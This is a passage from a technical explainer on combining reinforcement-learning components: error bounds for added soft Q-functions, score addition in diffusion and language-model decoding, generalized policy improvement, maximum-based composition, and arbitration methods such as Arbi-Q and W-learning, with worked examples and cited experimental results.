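Haarnoja and colleagues call their bound "likely quite loose". One reason is that the maximum in C is the value an opponent could get by steering the agent towards states where the components disagree most, and the real agent has no such opponent. Another is that the possible losses accumulate over time twice, first in C and then in L.

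Suppose the two policies differ by the same amount in every state and the discount is 0.9. For the sharp pair above, C is 6.7 and L is 60. With three actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no soft Q-value can exceed about 20, so a limit of 60 is uninformative. For the softer pair, C is 0.39 and L is 3.6, which is low enough to be informative.

Two deterministic policies that choose different actions have no overlap, and −2 log 0 is infinite, so the theorem puts no limit on the loss. An infinite bound doesn't show that the loss is large, though Haarnoja and colleagues take it as a sign that deterministic policies are poorly suited to being combined. Suppose one component values two actions at 1 and 0.99 and the other values them at 0.99 and 1. Their deterministic policies never agree, yet either action is within 0.01 of the best for both components.

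The infinity is also partly a matter of units. The penalty in reward is the temperature times the divergence, and as the temperature falls towards zero, one shrinks while the other grows. With equal weights of 1/2, the penalty α × ½D½ approaches

½(max Q₁ + max Q₂) − max ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

The disagreement from the previous section is finite whenever the Q-values are, so the same proof works with ordinary maxima in place of soft ones. Ordinary Q-functions therefore also have an error bound, though it may be large, and a designer can compute it without using entropy. Entropy regularization can make this bound smaller.

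### The price of a higher temperature

A high temperature tightens the bound by making every component act more randomly. The table below shows the effect in the vehicle example. The first column of results is C, the lemma's limit on the overestimate for going straight from distance 3. The other two give the average reward from following component L alone and from following the combination, counting 1 for passing on either side.

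| Temperature | Limit on the overestimate | L alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

From top to bottom, the combination improves and the gap between it and L nearly closes. But between 0.1 and 0.5, the gap narrows mostly because L gets worse. At 0.5, a vehicle that chose each action uniformly at random would earn 0.86, more than either L or the combination.

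A trained component can do worse than chance because the vehicle collects an entropy bonus at every step of the run, and swerving ends the run. At a temperature of 0.5, L's soft value for going straight is 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 for a swerve that is certain to succeed. Even the correct soft policy for the combined reward would go straight 55% of the time. The theorem measures the product policy's loss against that soft optimum, so it can guarantee a small loss even while the vehicle keeps heading for the obstacle.

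With a finite set of actions, this damage is limited. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that entropy can't exceed log n with n actions, so the soft optimum remains approximately optimal for plain reward. At temperature α and discount γ, the entropy bonuses over a whole run total at most α log n/(1 − γ), so the soft optimum gives up at most that much reward. With three actions and a discount of 0.9, the limit is 1.1 at a temperature of 0.1 and 5.5 at 0.5.

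Continuous actions have no such limit, because the entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower bound. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. An agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and gets a reward of 1 if its number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it picks.

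An agent that maximizes only reward should go to the good state and aim for the narrow target. At a temperature of 1, however, the soft value is about −0.6 for the good state and about −0.3 for the bad state. The entropy term adds log 2 = 0.69 in the bad state, where the agent is free to take any action, but log 0.2 = −1.61 in the good state, where it has to stay inside the narrow target. Soft actor-critic, a widely used entropy-regularized method, accordingly learned to go to the bad state. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which doesn't use this objective, learned to go to the good state.

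More training wouldn't have helped, because the bad state scores higher on the soft objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states of this kind to any problem with continuous actions can make the soft optimum arbitrarily bad without changing the ordinary optimum. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, but they also report that soft actor-critic always failed to steer a simulated quadrotor along a path under realistic physics, although it learned quickly under simplified physics and PPO succeeded under both. They note that entropy does well on many standard benchmarks, and they don't conclude that it is bad for control in general.

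Tasks that need precise actions make it difficult to choose a temperature for components that will be combined. A high temperature does the most damage on these tasks, but a low one produces sharp policies that overlap little.

### Pushing a cylinder

Haarnoja and colleagues tested adding value functions with and without entropy regularization. A simulated robot arm had to push a cylinder to one of four lines on a table. Three lines were parallel, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the fourth crossed them at y = −1. Any point on the target line would do, so a policy for x = −1 could leave the cylinder at any y.

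They trained a component for each line using soft Q-learning, DDPG and NAF (whose quadratic Q-functions can have only one peak). They then added pairs of Q-functions to push the cylinder to the three crossing points. For comparison, they trained each method directly on the combined tasks. The results are average distances from the target, so lower is better.

| Target | Training | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
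|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Direct | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Bottom left | Added | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | Direct | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Bottom middle | Added | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | Direct | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bottom right | Added | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The added functions did at least as well as direct training in every case except NAF's at the bottom right. Soft Q-learning was consistently good, but DDPG, which uses ordinary Q-functions and has no entropy bonus, did about as well. DDPG was best at the bottom right, and its average error over the three added tasks was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for soft Q-learning. The spread between runs was often as large as the differences, so the table doesn't show that entropy made addition work better. Haarnoja and colleagues accept that ordinary Q-functions can be combined reasonably well on simple problems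 like this one.

NAF had both the best and the worst result. Its error of 0.02 at the bottom middle fits the earlier finding that adding quadratics works when the true values are roughly quadratic. Its error of 0.43 at the bottom right was nearly half the distance between neighbouring lines, even though its components for the right-hand and bottom lines had errors of 0.09 and 0.17 by themselves. As with the fitted curves in the steering example, a component's performance on its own task poorly predicted how well it would work in a sum.

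In one of the combinations, one component's own policy never moved the cylinder to a position near the crossing point, yet the policy extracted from the sum did. This suggests that the soft components had learned more than their own behaviour showed. Once the Q-functions were trained, extracting a policy from their sum took almost no time and no new data. When Haarnoja and colleagues tried to train a soft Q-function for the combined task from the same recorded data, it failed to converge in a reasonable time.

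### Stacking blocks round an obstacle

The real robot arm from the first section is the more impressive demonstration. After about two hours of training, the stacking policy succeeded in all 20 trials without an obstacle, and it recovered when people pushed the arm far off course. When there was an obstacle, only the sum of the stacking and avoidance policies succeeded reliably.

This method suits a robot that can reach the block by many routes, because the stacking component doesn't have to fix the route and the avoidance component can determine it. But Haarnoja and colleagues didn't try adding ordinary Q-functions on this task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the success was due to entropy. Soft Q-learning took about ten minutes to learn a simpler task, moving the arm to a given point, and DDPG and NAF were much slower. This speed is a good reason to train the components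 with soft Q-learning, whether or not the method makes them easier to add.

In both experiments, some outcome fully satisfied both components. The cylinder could lie on two lines at once, and the arm could go around the obstacle and still stack the block. No such outcome exists for the vehicle or for the left-right grid task in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, where adding soft Q-functions fails.

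## Adding log-probabilities in robot policies and language models

Many current systems, such as language models and robot policies trained on demonstrations, output a probability distribution over what to do next instead of Q-functions. Designers can still combine two such systems by adding their log-probabilities, which produces the product policy of the previous section. But a robot's diffusion policy generates an action by removing noise in many small steps, and a language model writes an answer one token at a time. Designers add the log-probabilities at every step, and the result can differ from the product of the original distributions over whole actions or answers.

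### Adding scores at every noise level

To train a diffusion policy, designers add random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to predict the noise. The prediction gives the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-probability and points in the direction that makes the noisy action more probable. To produce an action, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the score as the noise level falls. (Flow policies learn the direction of movement from noise to action, and designers can combine them in much the same way.)

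The score of a product of distributions is the sum of their scores. According to *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024), this is exact when there is no noise. At higher noise levels, sampling requires the score of the product after noise is added, but the designer only has the score of each distribution with noise added separately. Summing those scores gives the wrong result because adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them is different from adding noise to their product.

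In an invented example, two policies choose where a gripper grips a bar. The first chooses a point near 0 cm 30% of the time and near 4 cm the other 70%. The second chooses a point near 0 cm 30% of the time and near 6 cm the other 70%. Each of these peaks is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. The policies share only the peak at 0 cm, so the product of their distributions has about 99% of its probability there.

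With a lot of noise, however, each policy's two peaks blur into one hump around its average, which is 2.8 cm for the first policy and 4.2 cm for the second, so the summed scores move the sample towards 3.5 cm. As the noise falls, the first policy's score points towards 4 cm and the second's towards 6 cm, and the two cancel at 5 cm. If the sampler starts with very strong noise and adds none during sampling, almost every sample ends up near 5 cm, where neither policy would normally grip.

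*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) reports that extra sampling steps at each noise level can repair this kind of error, and suggests that the choice of sampler may explain earlier failures to combine diffusion models. *Compositional Generative Modeling* (2024) says such a procedure is necessary for accurate results. The extra sampling can take a great many steps if the peaks are as far apart as they are on the bar. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) instead runs many samples together, gives each a weight that corrects for the error, and resamples them by weight. The theory is still incomplete. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining a successful combination, because earlier work had left this unclear.

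### Plans that average two routes

Researchers have measured a related failure, *mode averaging*, in planners that build a long route from short overlapping segments. The same diffusion model produces every segment, and the planner averages the scores where two segments overlap. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a route that can pass through either +1 or −1. If one segment heads for +1 and its neighbour for −1, the scores nearly cancel and the route stays near 0, where the training data has almost no routes. If five segments were each assigned a side independently and at random, all five would match only about 6% of the time.

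These experiments don't test conflicting aims, because the parts of the plan that conflict all have the same goal. They do show how often averaging scores produces an impossible plan. In a giant maze with a simulated four-legged robot, plans from an earlier planner, CompDiffuser, stayed clear of the walls only 15% to 60% of the time, depending on the task.

*Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by generating many candidate plans at once. The method repeatedly adds noise back and removes it, so that information can travel between distant segments, and it discards plans with improbable segments. Lee and colleagues' method, RCD, also adds noise to a candidate plan and removes it. A plausible plan comes back almost unchanged, but an averaged one shifts towards one of the real routes. RCD uses the size of this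 change as a penalty while building the plan.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks per maze, with 20 runs per task and five random seeds. The table shows the success rates in the giant mazes.

| Planner | Moving point | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score averaging | 29% | 20% |
| CompDiffuser | 69% | 67% |
| Guided search | 74% | 83% |
| RCD | 100% | 89% |

Guided search did better in Mishra and colleagues' own runs, at 87% and 85%, so its exact rank is uncertain. It also took 57 seconds to plan for the four-legged robot, while RCD took about 5.

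RCD also penalises disagreement between neighbouring segments. The success rates were 59% and 56% with only this penalty, and 95% and 79% with only the penalty for implausible plans. Penalising disagreement isn't enough, because neighbouring segments can agree on a point between the two routes.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm on six tasks, each requiring four to seven skills, such as using a hook to pull a cube within reach. In 50 trials per task, simple averaging succeeded 0% to 18% of the time and guided search 18% to 84%. Simple averaging succeeded 48% to 88% of the time when the robot had a separate model for each skill and was given the correct order of skills in advance. This suggests that many of its failures came from mixing different sequences of skills. In one averaged plan, for example, the robot puts down a hook it never picked up.

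### Two policies for the same task

Adding scores often helps when both policies are meant for the same task. In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined pretrained robot policies using weights that add up to 1. In six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, a policy that used three-dimensional scans succeeded 65% of the time, one that used images and language 40%, and their combination 72%. When a real robot had to place bottles, two policies succeeded in 7 and 11 of 20 trials, and their combination in 13.

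Cao and colleagues tried a range of weights for each task and chose the best. The range included using either policy alone, so the search was biased towards finding an improvement, and some of the smaller gains may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the result on a cup-placing task, where the combination succeeded 86% of the time and the separate policies 42% and 62%.

Their explanation is that both scores are imperfect estimates of the same true score, so averaging them can cancel some of the errors. This requires a single true score. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right because their aims require it, the difference isn't an error, and averaging won't bring the robot closer to a correct answer. The success of these combinations is therefore weak evidence about policies with conflicting aims.

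### Combining language models one token at a time

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Developers often tune a model towards an aim such as safety by rewarding whole answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine several models tuned in this way. At each point, they choose the token s with the highest value of

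w₁ log π₁(s) + … + wₙ log πₙ(s)

where πᵢ(s) is model i's probability for s, given the question and the text so far. A user can change the weights without retraining anything.

There is a good argument for this rule if it applies to whole answers. Let π₀ be the original model, Rᵢ(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. With the standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the best model for reward i is

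πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

Adding log-probabilities multiplies the models, so with weights that add up to 1 the combination is proportional to

π₀(y) exp((w₁R₁(y) + … + wₙRₙ(y))/β)

which is the best model for the combined reward under the same penalty. The argument requires all the models to share an original model and a penalty strength, and each to be optimal for its own reward. If they are only close to optimal, Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the loss, but it grows exponentially with a bound on how far tuning has moved the models from the original.

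The penalty also preserves information needed to combine the models. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the first reward gives four possible answers 1, −1, 0 and 1/2, and the second gives them −1, 1, 0 and 1/2. The fourth answer is the best compromise. Without a penalty, each tuned model would give only the answer with its highest reward, so their outputs would not distinguish the fourth answer from the third. With the penalty, and an original model that gives these two answers equal probability, both tuned models make the fourth more probable than the third.

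The one-step argument applies to a whole answer because no further choices follow it, but it usually doesn't apply to a single token. The probability a model gives a token is the total probability of all the answers it might write that continue with that token. Each model's probability is therefore based on that model writing the rest alone, just as the values from each of the vehicle's components were based on that component doing the rest of the driving. Shi and colleagues combine the models' probabilities token by token because scoring every possible answer is impractical, and they acknowledge that this may make the answers worse. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same approximation to combine a tuned model with its original, which lets a user adjust the strength of the tuning.

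### An answer neither model would normally give

Suppose a driver asks two language models for a way around a closed road. The model tuned for short routes nearly always recommends going left, and the one tuned for scenic routes nearly always recommends going right. Both occasionally send the driver straight on by mistake.

With equal weights, the rule picks the token with the highest geometric mean of the two probabilities.

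| Token | Short-route model | Scenic model | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token: "Left" | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| First token: "Right" | 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.026 |
| First token: "Go" | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| After "Go": "left" | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| After "Go": "right" | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.031 |
| After "Go": "straight" | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The first token is "Go", which is neither model's first choice. It scores well because the short-route model would nearly always follow it with "left" and the scenic model with "right". But after "Go", "straight" scores highest, so the answer sends the driver towards the closed road. Each model would give this answer only 1.5% of the time.

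Scoring whole answers would have prevented the mistake, because "Go straight" scores 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, while "Left" and "Right" each score 0.026. But the combined system can't delete "Go" after generating it. In a longer answer, both models would continue from the compromise, so one early token could commit them to a blend that neither would have produced from the start.

A system can reduce this risk by keeping several unfinished answers at once. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight each unfinished answer by how well it fits the combination and replace the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. With enough unfinished answers, the results approach the distribution for whole answers. Other work changes the combination rule. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces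 fixed weights with a rule designed to improve the worst-served objective, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines the models' parameters, then guides the merged model's output.

### Measured gains and losses

Chan and colleagues compared combining probabilities token by token with combining them over whole answers. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that fit both. Relative to whole-answer scoring, the token-by-token method gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because generic first words such as "a" are fairly likely after either opening.

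They then checked both methods against a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Over 200 completions, the whole-answer scores correlated at 0.96 with that prompt's probabilities, while the token scores correlated at only 0.09. This clearly demonstrates the error, but only for one pair of prompts, whose aims were compatible.

In Chan and colleagues' larger tests, which included mathematics and database queries, combining two models or two prompts usually worked better than using the better one alone. The exception was a set of multiple-choice questions. As with the robot policies, both members of each pair were meant for the same task.

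Shi and colleagues combined three models with different strengths. On a programming test, the models scored 41.7%, 26.2% and 27.4% separately, but only 22.0% when combined with equal weights. A program that begins with one solution and ends with another usually fails, which might explain the drop, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. With 75% of the weight on the programming model, the combination scored 45.1%, better than any single model. The equally weighted combination did raise the score on a reasoning test to 55.7%, from at most 49.4% for a single model, so its loss on the programming test was destructive interference only if programming was all that mattered.

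When Shi and colleagues balanced the conflicting aims of harmlessness and humour, their method did worse than training a new model on the combined reward. *EMORL* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tuned small models to write counselling replies that were reflective, empathetic or fluent, and reports that adding the models' token predictions works poorly, particularly when the objectives differ a lot.

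There is little evidence that conflicting aims cause harm through compromise tokens. The best-documented compromise token comes from two compatible prompts, and the clearest loss, on the programming test, has no established cause.

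## Taking the maximum instead of the sum

A compromise action wins a sum by collecting moderate scores from several components. Taking a maximum stops scores from piling up like this, but the phrase can refer to three different rules:

- The *highest-value rule* takes the action with the highest Q-value in any single component.
- *Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) calculates the combined reward that the agent would earn by taking an action and then following one component's policy. It does this for every component's policy and takes the action with the highest result.
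- *Arbitration* picks a component for the current step, and the agent takes that component's favourite action.

For the vehicle, the highest-value rule scores a swerve to either side at 1.0 and going straight at 0.72. GPI gives the same scores but calculates them from the combined reward. A swerve to either side earns 1 immediately. If the vehicle goes straight and then follows L's policy, it swerves left at distance 2, so going straight is worth 0.72. R's policy gives the same value. Under both rules, the vehicle swerves at once and earns 1.0, compared with 0.405 under the sum.

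The thicket and the meadow tie under the highest-value rule, because the leaves are worth 1.0 to hunger and the spring is worth 1.0 to thirst. GPI scores each place by what the animal would actually get there, 1.3 in the thicket and 1.0 in the meadow, so it correctly picks the thicket, unlike the sum.

### Why GPI does at least as well as any component

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proved that if the values of the component policies are accurate, an agent using GPI earns at least as much reward from every state as it would by following any one of those policies. When the reward is the combined reward, this rules out destructive interference.

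To see why, let Gᵢ(s, a) be the combined reward to expect from taking action a and then following component i's policy πᵢ. Let M(s, a) be the highest of these values. Then

Gᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γGᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] ≤ E[r + γ max M(s′, a′)]

because no action that πᵢ takes next can have a higher M than the best action. This holds for every component, so

M(s, a) ≤ E[r + γ max M(s′, a′)]

The summed value can be more than the agent will ever collect, because it assumes the agent follows several policies at once. M never overestimates what the agent collects, because at each step the agent either continues with the policy whose value M equals or switches to something at least as good.

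If the values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, errors of 0.01 could lower the agent's expected return by 0.2.

GPI also needs more information than a sum does. To evaluate L's policy on the combined reward, a designer must know how much of R's reward that policy would collect, which L's own Q-function doesn't include. With ten components, each action needs 100 values instead of ten. Barreto and colleagues store these values as *successor features*, which list how much of each kind of reward a policy will collect. The policy's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its current weight. This addition is safe because all the amounts describe the same policy.

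Barreto and colleagues argue that evaluating old policies on a new task can be worthwhile, even when a better one could be trained, because with successor features, new weights require almost no extra work. An animal that becomes thirstier, for example, can re-evaluate all its policies without learning anything new. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* notes that GPI also works with any other accurate way of evaluating policies. The paper also compares GPI with addition in experiments.

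### One aim or the other

A maximum suits a goal of the form "achieve A or B". The vehicle's goal has this form because it can't pass on both sides, so it never collects both rewards and their sum always equals the larger one. But the true Q-function of the combined reward is exactly the maximum of the two separate Q-functions, not their sum.

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, worked out when this is true in general. Their result requires that the outcomes of actions are certain, that the agent maximizes its total reward without a discount, and that the tasks' rewards differ only in the goal states, where the run ends. The maximum of the tasks' Q-functions is then the best possible Q-function for achieving any one of the goals.

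The main step is easy to follow. If action a leads with certainty to state s′, each task k has

Qₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Qₖ(s′, a′)

where r is the same for all the tasks. Taking the maximum over tasks on both sides gives the Bellman equation for the "or" task, because two maxima can change places. A maximum and a sum can't, and this was the source of the optimism in added Q-functions.

A maximum and an average can't change places either, so chance can break the result. Suppose a door leads at random to either a purple object or a blue one. The component for purple objects values the door at 0.5, and so does the component for blue ones. For an agent that wants either colour, the door is worth 1. The maximum is only 0.5, so the agent would prefer a 0.7 chance of reaching a purple object somewhere else. (The vehicle also faces chance, but its failed swerves are equally bad for both components,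 so the maximum is still exact.)

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the rule in a simple video game in which an agent moves around a grid containing a square and a circle in each of three colours. Each step gives a reward of -0.1, and collecting the right object gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. When the agent acted on the maximum of the two Q-functions, it took the shortest path to a purple or blue object without further training. They found it harder to train a network directly on the "or" task. At a high temperature the policy was too random, and at a low one it lost some of the options.

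They also prove a weighted version for soft Q-functions. With temperature α and weights that add up to 1, the combination is

Q = α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + … + wₙ exp(Qₙ/α))

provided that the new task's reward in each goal state is the same mixture of the old tasks' rewards. It works because, without a discount and with certain outcomes, the soft Bellman equation is linear in exp(Q/α), so a weighted sum of solutions is another solution. Reducing a component's weight to 0.1 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3α from its values. At a temperature of 1, this can easily change the agent's choice. At 0.01 it subtracts only 0.023, and as the temperature approaches zero, the weights stop mattering and the formula becomes an ordinary maximum. A designer who wants the weights to matter therefore has to accept a more random policy.

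Van Niekerk and colleagues credit Emanuel Todorov with an earlier version of this result. In 2009 he proved that optimal value functions can be combined exactly in a class of problems whose Bellman equation is linear in this way. He also introduced the restriction that the tasks' rewards differ only in goal states. His framework was limited to problems with known dynamics and few enough states to list in a table, whereas van Niekerk and colleagues trained neural networks on images of the game.

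For "A and B", they resort to averaging the Q-functions. The average for "blue" and "square" usually took the agent to the blue square, but its path was sometimes poor near the beige square. That square satisfies one of the two aims, so the averaged function has a local peak there. Averaging is only an approximation, with the error limit that Haarnoja and colleagues proved for averaged soft Q-functions.

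Taking the maximum also works for an agent that wants every object and can collect them one at a time. Van Niekerk and colleagues took the maximum of the Q-functions for all three colours and let the run continue after each object, and the agent collected them all. The agent between three fruits and a wall would do the same. The highest value is γ for a step towards a fruit and only γ² for walking into the wall, so the agent never prefers to wait.

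### What a maximum overlooks

The highest-value rule uses only the highest score. In the café example, it chooses a café that scores 10 for food or for quiet and misses the one that scores 7 for both. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives a two-action example of the problem.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Second component | 0 | 0.9 |

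The highest value is 1.1, so the agent takes action 1. Action 2 would lower the first component's value by only 0.1 and raise the second's by 0.9.

Increasing the second component's rewards by a third would fix this choice. But in a thesis with the same title, Humphrys (1997) adds another state in which the components' roles are reversed. Getting action 2 in the original state requires multiplying the second component's values by at least 1.22, while the reversed state requires multiplying them by at most 0.82, so no single rescaling works for both states.

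Penalties are a more serious problem for the highest-value rule. Suppose a shortcut to some food runs along a cliff. The food component values the shortcut at 0.5 and a detour at 0.4, and the danger component values them at −1 and 0. The highest number is 0.5, so the agent takes the shortcut, and the −1 has no effect on the choice. A component that only gives penalties can't determine the choice when another component gives any action a positive value.

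GPI avoids all these mistakes when the choice has no later steps, because it scores every action by the combined reward. But it can miss an opportunity that needs two choices in a row. Suppose an agent on the main street can pick a café that scores 10 for food alone, pick one that scores 10 for quiet alone, or turn into a side street. The side street has the café that scores 7 for both, one that scores 8 for food alone, and one that scores 8 for quiet alone. Once there, the food component's policy would pick the café that scores 8 for food, and the quiet component's policy would pick the one that scores 8 for quiet. GPI therefore values the side street at 8, and the agent stays on the main street for 10. The sum values the side street at 8 + 8 = 16, which is too high but leads the agent to the better choice, the café worth 7 + 7 = 14.

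#### Switching back and forth

Under any rule that picks a winner at each step, a small change in the values can change the winner. Suppose a robot is midway between two charging stations, each ten steps away, and a charge is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9, a step to the left raises the left station's value to 0.43 and lowers the right station's to 0.35. The robot should keep going left unless errors in its values are larger than this gap. If each station starts 40 steps away, the gap after one step is only about 0.003, so slight errors that vary from state to state can send the robot back and forth.

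An agent can also switch too often even when its values are correct. Humphrys discusses an example from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, in which an animal finds food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats a little, which makes its thirst stronger than its hunger, so it sets off south while still hungry. One remedy is to give each component control for a minimum time. Another is to switch only when the new winner is ahead by a clear margin, though this also delays some switches that the animal should make.

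### Components with inflated numbers

If a programmer multiplies one component's rewards by ten, that component can dominate the highest-value rule. GPI is also affected, because the inflated rewards go into the combined reward. Simpkins and Isbell, whose rabbit had this trouble with a sum, draw on an argument by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) that no rule for combining components can be ideal. The argument treats the components as voters and lists five properties that a good rule should have:

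- It works for any set of components.
- If every component prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- The choice between A and B doesn't depend on what the components think of some other action C.
- Rescaling one component's values doesn't change the choice.
- No single component always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five. This is a version of a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If the scale of the values carries no information, the rule can use little except each component's ranking of the actions, and these rankings can form a cycle. Suppose one component ranks north above east above south, another ranks east above south above north, and a third ranks south above north above east. Whichever direction the agent chooses, two of the three components prefer the same other direction.

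The theorem also assumes that adding a constant to a component's values doesn't change the choice. If all values are positive and zero has a fixed meaning, multiplying the components' values gives a ranking that rescaling them doesn't change. But with this rule the vehicle drives at the obstacle, because the product is 0 for each swerve and 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 for going straight.

A sum gives up the fourth property. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed giving up the fifth instead, by adding a component that decides which of the others to follow. Simpkins and Isbell built one called Arbi-Q, a reinforcement learner that has its own reward and whose actions are to select a component. For the rabbit, this reward was 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Arbi-Q doesn't use the size of the components' Q-values. It learns from its own reward to select the wolf component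 when the wolf is close and the food component otherwise.

When the components had comparable rewards, Arbi-Q scored about the same as the sum. Multiplying the wolf component's rewards by ten lowered the sum's score but not Arbi-Q's. Arbi-Q did equally well with components trained by ordinary Q-learning, even though their value estimates are optimistic. The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator was rewarded with the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both methods, whereas the sum does not use that score.

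Arbi-Q still requires somebody to decide how much food is worth relative to safety, but they do so once, in the arbitrator's reward, and can then use components from different programmers unchanged. An arbitrator that has learned its task perfectly also earns at least as much of its own reward as any component would alone, since it could always choose that component.

Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge two limits. The action always comes from one component, so the agent can't take a good compromise that no component ranks first. The arbitrator may also need the whole state as input, which reduces the benefit of splitting the task. In the rabbit's world, the arbitrator's table would have 15,625 × 2 entries, half as many as a single learner with four actions would need.

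### Giving control to whichever component would lose most

An arbitrator can also choose by comparing what the components stand to lose. Humphrys introduced this idea in 1995 as *W-learning*. Suppose component k currently controls the agent and would take action aₖ. Every other component i has a favourite action aᵢ and would lose

Wᵢ = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aₖ)

In the original version, each component learns its losses from experience, by comparing what it expected with what it got when another component was in control. In *negotiated* W-learning, the agent calculates the losses directly from the Q-values before it acts:

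1. Pick a component at random to lead, and set its W to zero.
2. Calculate what every other component would lose if the agent took the leader's favourite action.
3. If the largest loss is greater than the leader's W, the component with that loss becomes the leader, and its loss becomes the new W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the leader stays the same, and take its favourite action.

In the two-action example, the second component would lose 0.9 if the agent took action 1, and the first would lose only 0.1 if it took action 2, so the agent takes action 2. With two components, this rule always picks whichever of their two top-ranked actions has the higher sum, so W-learning is the same as adding values except that it considers only those two actions.

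This saves the vehicle, since going straight is neither component's favourite action. But W-learning doesn't remove optimism from the values. In the thicket-and-meadow example, hunger would lose 0.2 if the animal went to the meadow, and thirst would lose 0.7 if it went to the thicket. Thirst therefore takes control, and the animal earns 1.0 instead of 1.3, as it did with the sum.

Humphrys expected a variant to work better when all the components share the same actions, but didn't test it. The variant considers every action and takes the one for which the worst-off component loses least. If the vehicle swerves, one component loses 1.0, while if it goes straight, each loses only 0.28. The vehicle would therefore go straight, and would do so again at distance 2, earning 0.405.

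With more components, W-learning and the sum can select different actions even among the components' favourites. In one of Humphrys's examples, one component values two actions at 10 and 0, and six others value them at 3 and 5. The second action has the higher sum, 30 to 28. W-learning selects the first, because one component would otherwise lose 10, while each of the others loses only 2. Humphrys defends this choice by arguing that the first component may never get another chance. But a Q-value already includes future rewards, so if the values are exact for the policy the agent will follow, the second action is better for the combined reward.

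W-learning also makes an agent more likely to finish what it has started. Humphrys's experiments used a discount factor of 0.6, so a component that could get a reward of 1 immediately loses 0.4 if it is delayed by one step. If the reward is one step further away, the component loses only 0.24 from the same delay. An animal at its food will therefore keep eating until its thirst is clearly stronger than its hunger, without a timer.

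The experiments used a simulated house robot that had to vacuum dirt, recharge, put out fires, watch strangers and stay out of the family's way. These are the best scores Humphrys found, in points per 100 steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with a strict order of tasks | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with each component seeing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Learned controller that chooses a component | 13.6 |
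| W-learning with the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest-value rule | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

The highest-value rule did surprisingly well. Humphrys suggests that this house had few cases like the two-action example, because moving in a slightly different direction rarely reduced any component's reward by much. He also used an evolutionary search to find the best reward sizes for eight components, for both the W-learning methods and the highest-value rule. The learned controller had five components and no such search, so its lower score may not mean the method is worse. The search also made the problem of scale harder to see, because multiplying a component's rewards by ten also multiplies its losses by ten.

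Humphrys didn't test summing in this house. Simpkins and Isbell say that negotiated W-learning has since done worse than summing on problems like the rabbit's. Negotiated W-learning's high score in the house therefore doesn't show that it is better than summing in general.

### Letting a second task choose among near-ties

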